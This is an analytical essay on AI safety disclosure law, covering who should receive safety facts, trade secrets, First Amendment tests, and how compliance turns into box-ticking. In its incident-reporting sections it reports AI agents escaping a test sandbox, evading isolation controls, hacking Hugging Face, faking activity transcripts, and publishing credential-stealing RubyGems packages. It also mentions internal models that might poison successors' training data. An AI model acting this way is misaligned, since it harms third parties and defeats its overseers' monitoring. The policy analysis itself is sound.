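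Readers of AI disclosures also need to be able to act on what they learn. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* finds that persuasion and market pressure rarely change how polluters behave, and that disclosure laws do better when they work through legal mechanisms. SB 53 includes one such mechanism, fines for developers that break their own frameworks. But if a developer has followed its framework, officials can't use SB 53 to stop the release of a model, even if a report shows them that it is dangerous.

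## Who should receive which facts

A fact about a dangerous model helps only if it reaches someone who can understand and act on it. It may also reach someone who will misuse it, and this becomes more likely as the developer tells more people. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients, 40% with 50, and 99% with 500. A developer may therefore have a duty to give a regulator details that it should keep out of a system card.

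### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

In 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government, which kept the findings secret for months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the private conversations began in the summer and also involved Google to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, though VandeHei could not establish whether they all agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

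On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, publicly urged organisations to switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the discoveries and said they posed no immediate threat to the public. The two companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates, but disclosed that they would move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

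A bank can act on that much, because it needs to know which standards to replace and how urgently, but not how the attack works, whereas a foreign spy agency would want the method most of all. In July, Anthropic had openly published two other attacks. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a cut-down version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, so publishing them carried little risk, and it let other cryptographers check the work.

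The secrecy about the later discoveries did harm. Organisations that first heard of the problem in December had lost several months in which they could have started to switch. The news then came out in pieces, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. The companies also said that they had reported the weaknesses "promptly", but withheld the dates needed to check this. There may be a good reason to hide the dates from the public, since they could show an adversary how quickly a model finds such flaws, but that reason wouldn't apply to, say, a congressional committee with security clearance.

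California's incident rules would probably not have required the companies to tell anyone, because SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident do not include a flaw that researchers find in a test and nobody has exploited.

### The public

Most people can do little with a safety fact when they choose a chatbot, but they can use it when they vote, campaign or complain. For these purposes they need fairly simple facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether it uses much more powerful models than it sells. A model's score on a biology test would mean little to most of them without an expert's explanation.

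Publishing a fact gives it to every criminal and competitor, so a later leak can do no further harm. Anyone who wants to publish it therefore has to consider what the most harmful reader could do with it, as well as the typical one.

Publication also guards against officials who learn of a danger and do nothing or respond badly. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the encryption problem well. If officials blocked a safe model or approved a dangerous one, nobody outside could object. The government could publish how many models it had reviewed and how many it had stopped without revealing how to misuse any of them.

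### Danger and trade secrets

Developers have two main reasons to keep a fact from the public. The fact might help someone cause harm, or it might be a trade secret. A trade secret is information that its owner takes care to protect and that is valuable because competitors don't have it.

The danger of disclosure depends on the level of detail. Announcing that a model found a weakness helps an attacker much less than publishing the method, though it still helps a little, because people search harder for something they know exists. The danger also depends on whether attackers or defenders can act faster. If software makers can fix a flaw in two weeks, a developer can reasonably publish the details in the third. But replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government offices takes years, and until that is done, the details help attackers more than defenders.

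Losing a trade secret mainly hurts the company, and companies would spend less on research if rivals could copy every discovery. But when a company withholds a fact about a danger to strangers, it leaves them to bear a risk so that it can keep an advantage. A confidential report to a regulator removes most of the conflict between the company's advantage and their safety, since the regulator doesn't sell a competing model. It works less well for facts that someone could use to do harm, because a thief can steal them from the regulator too.

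Either reason can become a pretext for hiding something embarrassing, and the dispute over California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, shows how hard it is to tell when that is happening. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle, but found that xAI had not described its own precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page by critics of the lawsuit, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people.

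The training data summaries that companies have published so far are too general to show rivals what to collect. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could do this, and a clever selection of public material can be valuable even though no single item in it is secret. But according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), OpenAI's summary lists broad groups such as public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data. A rival would learn almost nothing from it, and an illustrator who wanted to know whether OpenAI had used her drawings wouldn't learn much either.

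A pretext is easier to spot if the company must state what kind of fact it is withholding and what harm publication would do. Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. But the developer doesn't routinely have to show that version to anyone.

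### Regulators

A regulator can do more with a fact than most recipients, but only within its powers. The European AI Office can restrict the sale of a model, so a frank account of the model's remaining risks could affect whether Europeans can use it. California's Office of Emergency Services can't stop a release, but if it learns that a developer's internal model is dangerous, it can prepare for an emergency or alert other officials.

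Regulators also differ in what they can understand. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff both to test the best models by attacking them and to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. A state emergency office could hardly have judged the mathematics in the cryptography case. A law that sends every report to one office should therefore let that office share reports with specialists elsewhere.

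The agency with the most expertise may have interests that conflict with the public's. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could benefit from a weakness that the public needs fixed. Nothing suggests that the NSA delayed its warning for this reason, and VandeHei says the warning came sooner than the companies had expected. Still, this possible conflict is a reason to tell a second body as well, such as the civilian Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the companies did.

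A leak from a regulator could do more damage than a leak from any one developer, because the regulator may hold every developer's secrets. Officials could read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices and take away only their own conclusions.

### Models that stay inside the company

Regulators are often the only outsiders who hear about the models that developers use privately, and the laws say little about what they should hear. SB 53 asks for a summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, but doesn't list what the summary must contain. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* tries to fill this gap. It concentrates on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, writing training data or maintaining the systems on which the company trains its next model. A model doing this work could damage its successors if it had picked up harmful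 aims, for example by poisoning their training data. The paper sorts the facts into four categories:

| Category | What outsiders could learn | Risk of publishing | Suggested protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, such as how far internal models surpass released ones | How fast AI is improving, and where new dangers may appear | Rivals see research plans and may speed up their own | Tell regulators first and publish after a short delay; give broad figures |
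| Usage, such as tasks and how long models work without human direction | How much damage a mistake could do | Rivals see working methods; critics see how little humans check | Publish general uses and share details in confidence |
| Safety measures, such as monitoring and attempts to fool it | Whether the safeguards work | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade them | Publish an outline and show details to trusted outsiders |
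| Governance, such as who has access and which uses are banned | Whether insiders could misuse a model | Weak procedures embarrass the company | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

Companies already publish some of these facts. *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase. The company's August 2026 risk report also described two internal models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that one was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and would never be released outside the company.

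For a regulator worried about losing control of AI, the share of code that a human expert checks matters more than the share that a model writes. The paper would prioritise four disclosures: the share of code changes to frontier models' training systems that a human expert checks, how internal models' abilities differ from those of public ones, what safety measures the company uses, and which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond. The paper suggests a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly.

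The paper argues, optimistically, that summaries and confidential channels can deal with most of the risks. Its case is strongest for trade secrets and less convincing for reputation. It acknowledges that pressure to publish could discourage a company from examining its own procedures closely, the same problem that a duty to publish creates for testing. Keeping the report confidential spares the company bad headlines but not a regulator's disapproval, so the company still has some incentive not to look closely.

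The paper also accepts that outsiders can't easily verify a report on a model they have never used. It argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their statements leave a written record that someone could later use against them. But that record deters lying only if the truth is likely to come out, and the truth about an internal model may stay hidden.

### Independent evaluators

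Evaluators can help close this gap because they test the developer's claims and can find faults the developer missed. The internal-deployments paper describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways round safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them versions the public couldn't use. These findings changed decisions quickly because the developers could repair the faults.

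Evaluators need much more detail than any other recipient, including how the safeguards work and sometimes a copy of the model without those safeguards. They understand the material better than most regulators do. But a leak would show attackers the system's weak points, and evaluators are small organisations that may be less able to protect secrets than a large developer. Giving them access to the developer's own computers is usually safer than sending them files.

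Confidentiality makes a company more willing to let an evaluator in, and less likely to clean up beforehand. But the evaluator can then learn something alarming that it has promised not to repeat. An agreement can address this by letting the developer remove technical details, but not conclusions, from the evaluator's report, or by letting the evaluator go to a regulator. METR did this sort of work in 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

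### Businesses that build on a model

A company that sells hospital software built on someone else's model has to decide which model to use, what to let it do and when a person must check its work. The company can use facts such as how often the model invents a drug dose, whether an update changed its behaviour, and whether attackers have found a way to make it reveal patient records. It doesn't need to know how the model performed on a test of pathogen design, unless the result might lead the developer to withdraw the model.

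The software company's engineers can understand such facts if they concern the company's own use of the model. A general safety score helps less, because a model that summarises letters reliably may be poor at arithmetic.

A developer with 10,000 business customers can't expect them all to keep a secret, so it should assume that any notice it sends them will become public. It can still fix the flaw first, then tell the customers who have to install something, and publish the details once most of them have done so. Developers can release a model's dangerous abilities in stages too. In September 2026 OpenAI publicly announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, but according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), it initially limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

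### Insurers

An insurer decides whether to cover a developer or its customers, at what price and on what conditions. Suppose one developer has a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million loss and another has a 3% chance, but the insurer can't tell which is which. Its expected payouts are $500,000 a year for one and $1.5 million for the other, so it may charge both $1 million plus its costs. If it could see their incident records, it would charge the safer developer about $500,000 less and the riskier one about $500,000 more. This would reward safety without requiring the public to read the records.

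Insurers are good at interpreting records of frequent losses, such as data breaches. They have no such record for an AI-assisted pandemic, and a policy with a $100 million limit gives them little reason to care whether the damage would be $1 billion or $1 trillion. Developers may worry that an insurer will use what it learns to refuse a claim, or that the information will reach rivals it also covers. An insurer should usually be able to set a price from past incidents and the results of a security check, without seeing model weights or attack methods.

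### Investors

Investors decide what a company is worth and can put pressure on its managers. Companies that sell shares to the American public must tell investors about important risks, and may have to pay damages if they mislead them. These rules led Anthropic to tell investors, in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. The threshold is for when AI greatly accelerates the company's progress, and it applies if the company either observes the acceleration or expects it. Anthropic based its conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen from current models.

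A safety regulator would read reaching this threshold as a warning that models might soon improve faster than anyone could test them, while an investor might well read it as good news. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes AI that improves AI as Anthropic's core business plan, which the company says it must achieve to keep up with its rivals. If so, reaching the threshold is a sign that the plan is working.

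Disclosure under securities law depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, so it covers dangers to third parties only if they could also cost the company money. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much damage a pandemic does. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentioned the risk of human extinction only briefly in its October filing and played it down. But Anthropic kept revising the filing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes new text on AI safety in an early November version, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November.

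These filings are public, so they should not contain dangerous details. They are useful to regulators as well as investors, because regulators can compare them with what companies tell governments. Axios observes that OpenAI and Anthropic want to convince Wall Street that their businesses are growing fast while assuring governments that their models don't pose unacceptable risks. A company that tells investors that AI is transforming its research would find it hard to tell officials that its internal models do nothing important.

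### Rival developers

Other developers can understand almost any technical fact about a model, and they could use some of these facts to prevent harm. If one company discovers a phrase that makes its model ignore its safeguards, its competitors can test their own models the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, so other developers may find them too. A warning about what to restrict would be useful to those developers even without the mathematics.

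Other facts would only help rivals compete. The internal-deployments paper warns that if one company revealed a large shift of computing power towards its own research, others might feel they had to speed up. Rivals can also use a competitor's weaker safety procedures as an excuse not to improve their own. A company that reveals a flaw is embarrassed while its rivals get much of the benefit, so companies will probably share less than would be best for everyone. A neutral body can reduce the embarrassment by passing on the flaw without naming the company.

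### Redactions, totals and delays

A developer can publish a document with the sensitive passages blacked out and give the regulator a full copy. The regulator can then check whether the blacked-out passages are dangerous. Without that check, readers have to trust whoever made the redactions. Illinois will require developers to publish their annual audits in redacted form, and METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic also came out with redactions.

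A regulator can also add up incident reports and publish only the totals, as California will do from 2027. Leaving out the names should make companies more willing to report, but it stops buyers from identifying and avoiding the worst developer. When few companies report, the totals may still reveal how many incidents a rival had. If only two developers report and the published total is seven, a developer that reported two incidents knows that its rival reported five.

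Delayed release works well when a secret becomes less dangerous with time. A software flaw becomes harmless once users have installed the repair, and a research plan loses most of its commercial value once the resulting model is on sale. Some facts stay dangerous for longer. If an attacker has recorded encrypted messages from 2026, a decryption method published in 2032 could still expose them, even if everyone had switched to safer standards by then. The delay also needs to end on a set date or after a set event, such as the release of a repair, because otherwise a company can always say that publication would be premature.

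### Three tests for compelled speech

In the United States, a disclosure law must also satisfy the courts, whichever form the government chooses. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak, as well as its power to silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that a disclosure law's chances in court depend heavily on which of three tests a judge applies.

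| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it; few laws survive |
| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, and no undue burden; most laws survive |

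Commercial speech originally meant speech that proposes a deal, such as an advertisement. Courts have extended the term to cover facts that help people decide whether to make a deal, but they disagree about how broadly it applies.

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about a lawyer, Zauderer, whose advertisement told clients that they would owe no fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. For decades, judges usually applied the same test to factual disclosures by businesses. But in 2018, the Court struck down a Californian law that made crisis pregnancy centres post notices about services, including abortion. In that case, *NIFLA v. Becerra*, it refused to apply the *Zauderer* test because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

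Courts have since treated scientific questions, as well as political ones, as controversial. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have blocked cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide, the chemical behind the coffee warning, because scientists disagree about the risk. A law that made developers write "this model could help someone build a bioweapon" might be blocked for the same reason. A law that made them publish which tests they ran, and the scores, would be much easier to defend.

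### Policies, facts and opinions

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderated content. The court objected to making companies address hate speech, racism, misinformation and other disputed subjects in categories the state had chosen. It treated these reports as noncommercial speech and applied strict scrutiny. The judges suggested that the state could still require companies to publish their terms of service and existing policies.

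A safety framework partly resembles both the permitted and the forbidden parts of that law. It is a company's own policy, and some developers published theirs before any law required it. But SB 53 lists ten topics the framework must cover, and a developer might argue that the state is making it take a position on what counts as a catastrophic risk.

The court's latest decision on disclosure, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, separates facts from opinions more sharply. On 9 November 2026 a divided panel ruled on two Californian climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It found that the state probably couldn't make them estimate their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California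 Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the risk reports required predictions about future laws, lawsuits and reputational harm, and judgements about how climate change should affect a company's plans. The ruling is preliminary, and WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) expects further appeals.

A developer's test scores are like a company's figures for its own emissions, while the developer's opinion of the chance that its model will contribute to a disaster is more like the climate risk reports. The comparison isn't exact, because the developer is describing its own product, which it knows better than anyone else does, rather than the future of the whole economy. Still, a state would have a stronger case for requiring a company to disclose tests, results and decisions than for requiring it to explain why the remaining risk is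 acceptable, as the EU's Code of Practice does.

The ruling raises two further problems for AI laws. The court accepted the emissions reports partly because studies showed that mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%, and no comparable study exists for AI risk. The court also connected the reports to investors, since high emissions might mean lower returns. The best argument for mandatory AI disclosure is that it protects people who are neither customers nor investors, but a state that wants courts to apply the gentler tests has to show that the facts also matter to one of those groups.

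For the climate risk reports, the court suggested that California could instead reward companies for volunteering information or regulate emissions directly. Many legislators regard required disclosure as milder than a limit on what companies may do, but a judge concerned with free speech may regard it as harsher, because a limit on emissions doesn't compel speech. Safe harbours and other inducements to disclose may therefore be more likely than a mandate to survive a court challenge, provided that the company has a real choice.

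### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The courts have begun to apply these rules to AI in xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013. The law requires a "high-level summary" of training data covering twelve topics, including the data's sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech because they help people compare models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). For instance, someone seeking medical advice from a model might reasonably ask whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

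Bernal was inclined to think the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He did so because the Supreme Court has mostly used *Zauderer* for misleading advertisements, and xAI's case was very different. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning once both sides had produced more evidence, for example by showing that the summaries were of little use to consumers.

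xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* announces a brief on California's side of the free-speech question, arguing that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about products. This is notable because the institute exists to defend free speech.

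The company also argues that AB 2013 takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Conventus Law notes that AB 2013 has no exemption for trade secrets, and that forced disclosure can count as a taking if it has an economic impact and upsets reasonable investment expectations. That argument should be harder to use against SB 53, which allows redaction.

### Confidential reports

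Sending facts to a regulator in confidence avoids much of the trade secret problem and spares a company from criticising its own product in front of customers. Governments also collect a lot of private information, such as tax returns, with few free-speech cases. Judges would therefore probably be more tolerant of SB 53's confidential summaries of internal risk than of a duty to publish the same text.

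Confidentiality may not be enough to save a disclosure requirement in court, however. Another California law required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children and give them to the attorney general on request. The law kept these reports from the public, but the Ninth Circuit still blocked the requirement in 2024 because it made businesses "opine on" the risk of harm. Confidential reports also don't inform buyers, so a state can't easily defend requiring them as a regulation of commercial speech and would have to justify it on public safety grounds instead. That should be easiest when the law requires facts about something that has already happened, such as which model's weights were stolen and when.

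## How compliance becomes box-ticking, and what prevents it

A disclosure is box-ticking if it complies with the law but gives readers nothing they can use. Nobody can fine the developer for this, because it hasn't broken the law. The developer may not mean to hide anything, since an anxious lawyer can produce the same document as one who wants to conceal something. One way to recognise box-ticking is to check whether a careful developer and a careless one could both truthfully publish the same statement. If they could, readers can't use it to tell them apart.

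| Form of box-ticking | Example | What readers still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording that fits any model | "We test every model rigorously for catastrophic risks" | What the tests of this model found |
| A promise too vague to break | "We add appropriate safeguards when risks are significant" | When the developer will act, and how |
| Volume that hides the important fact | A failed safeguard, described on page 140 of 200 | That page 140 matters most |
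| Tests chosen because the model will pass | An afternoon of questions about pathogens, with no dangerous answers | What a determined expert could get from the model |
| A narrow reading of a reporting rule | "No reportable incidents," after an agent broke into another company's servers and nobody got hurt | That the break-in happened |

California's SB 53 leaves room for all of these, because the developer writes its own framework, picks the tests and is the first to judge whether an incident counts. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning. AI companies have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Box-ticking becomes likely if the government doesn't carry out those checks.

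### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework. At that level, the framework requires extra safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards. That would breach SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

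Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The company said the watchdog had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". According to the model's system card, the safeguards apply only when high cybersecurity risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' opinions.

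The Midas Project replied that an older, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

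Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI wrote the promise, interpreted it, and chose the tests that determined whether it applied. To win a case, the attorney general would have to prove what the promise meant. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, but a company can argue that its reading only clarifies the framework and changes nothing.

The complaint was possible only because OpenAI's framework tied specific safeguards to a specific risk level. If OpenAI had promised only "appropriate measures", the Midas Project would have had no specific commitment to cite. Other developers may have noticed that vague promises are harder to challenge.

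There is less evidence on whether SB 53 has made frameworks more or less specific. In 2025, before the law took effect, Stelling and colleagues found many commitments too vague to check. Scoring the current frameworks on the same 65 criteria would show whether they have improved. New York's rules will provide another test from January 2027, because they require developers to describe their practices "in detail". If a company publishes the same text for New York as for California, that requirement will have had little effect.

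### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 AI agents were involved, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, and some faked the transcripts of their activity. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European AI Office.

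It is unclear whether any law required the company to do so. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law and AI, examines the European rules. The AI Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but its definition was meant for finished AI systems rather than the models inside them. The only part of the definition that might cover the attack is serious harm to property, but this appears to mean physical property, and the attack damaged none.

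The European Commission's guidelines and its Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, extend the duty to serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither binds a court. A company could also argue that the documents cover only attacks on a model, although LawAI makes a good case that they include attacks carried out by a model.

Another difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the European market, while the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the break-in at Hugging Face. LawAI thinks Sol's part in the attack was probably enough to bring the whole incident under the Act. If only internal models had taken part, the argument for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

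SB 53 probably didn't require a report either. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or enormous damage. The fourth, a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, comes closer, because some of the agents faked their transcripts. But it applies only if the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and LawAI thinks no developer can judge that with confidence. The law also covers only models above its computing threshold, and public information doesn't show whether the main attacker exceeded it. The New York and Illinois laws use nearly the same definitions, so they will have the same gaps.

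OpenAI's openness about Hugging Face was therefore the opposite of box-ticking. Its handling of an earlier incident is harder to judge. In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident. That would mean OpenAI read the trigger for reporting narrowly, but its reasoning isn't public.

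### Long reports and worn-out tests

A long report doesn't prove that a company is burying something. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) runs to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz found almost all of it meaningfully new. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the document for cybersecurity specialists, picks out an eleven-month gap in the company's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic noticed the gap only later, and then revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. A company that wanted only to satisfy the law would be unlikely to have volunteered this. Still, most officials will read little beyond the roughly four-page summary of findings, so what a company puts there matters more than the report's length.

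Outsiders rarely see the tests a developer decided against, so they can't easily tell when it chose a test because its model would pass. LawAI points out that SB 53 makes this kind of selection easy for internal models. A developer has to send the state only the assessments it chooses to carry out, so it can limit what officials learn by assessing less.

Even an honest developer has trouble when its tests saturate, which happens when models do so well that the tests can no longer measure their progress. By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research, so the company's risk report that month relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that people often give badly calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that the report's argument overlooked the possibility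 of AI greatly speeding up research before it can do all of it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety policy has two conditions. The company must observe or expect that its models' capabilities are improving at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI is the cause.

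The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how it differed. In private, Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

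On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it found that the public report had understated the acceleration, and thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The second publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on eleven weeks of work with internal data. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They did not ask to use the unreleased models, and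 Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and called that judgement very uncertain too.

With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means almost nothing. Anthropic's public sentence was true of its best estimate and may even have been true of its research. But readers learned only which side of the line the estimate fell on, not how close it was or that the company thought the true value might be on the other side. They would have learned both if Anthropic had been required to publish the estimate and its range.

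Readers of METR's assessment could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed this material, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still give its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the missing evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from speeding up further. Legislators would probably want to see that analysis most.

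Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the redacted material was commercially sensitive. Commercial sensitivity is a much stronger reason to keep evidence from rivals than from a legislature. The British MP Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full text. Anthropic declined on 4 December, and Byrne wrote back the same day to ask for a confidential copy by 11 December. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena a copy.

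### Naming the facts

A law that requires particular facts leaves less room for vague wording than one that requires a policy. LawAI recommends this approach for SB 53's incident rules. Developers would have to report any theft of unreleased model weights, any case of a model evading its developer's controls, any autonomous cyberattack and any disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not someone was hurt. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so nobody would have to work out whether the model responsible was above the computing threshold. The Hugging Face breach would clearly qualify, and the RubyGems incident probably would too.

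Direct questions have led companies to disclose new information before. When the Foundation Model Transparency Index asked them how they protect their model weights, some described their methods for the first time.

A fixed list goes out of date, however, so LawAI would let California's Office of Emergency Services add new kinds of incident by regulation. Developers would also have to report near misses they considered important. They would have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

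The proposal could produce too many reports. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent sessions a day and an agent bypasses a minor control in one of every 10,000. The developer would have to send the state ten reports a day. Officials could let the developer group trivial cases, but somebody would then have to decide what counts as trivial, which would bring back some of the judgement LawAI wants to remove.

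Governments can also make reporting more attractive. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further and shielding companies from sanctions when they report, as aviation regulators do. This should bring in more reports, but it would also let some careless companies escape punishment. A narrower version would bar officials from using the report itself as evidence but let them punish whatever they could prove by other means.

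### Explaining departures

Because SB 53 holds developers to their frameworks, a vague promise is safer for them than a precise one. Lawmakers could make vagueness less attractive by letting developers depart from their frameworks if they say so before release, identify the clause and give their reasons. Developers would then be fined for departures they didn't explain.

The GPT-5.3-Codex case gives some support to this idea. Outsiders could argue about OpenAI's reading of its framework because the company had explained that reading in the system card. But OpenAI published the explanation when it released the model, so no one could object before people were using it.

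Explanations can also become boilerplate. A developer could write "Our experts judged the safeguards unnecessary" about any model. The duty to explain would need to cover the evidence, such as which autonomy tests the developer ran and what result would have changed its decision. Someone would also need the power to reject bad explanations, or developers could break any promise as long as they gave a reason.

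### Penalties for false statements

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Anthropic's statement "not yet by a factor of 2" would probably be exempt, since it matched the company's best estimate.

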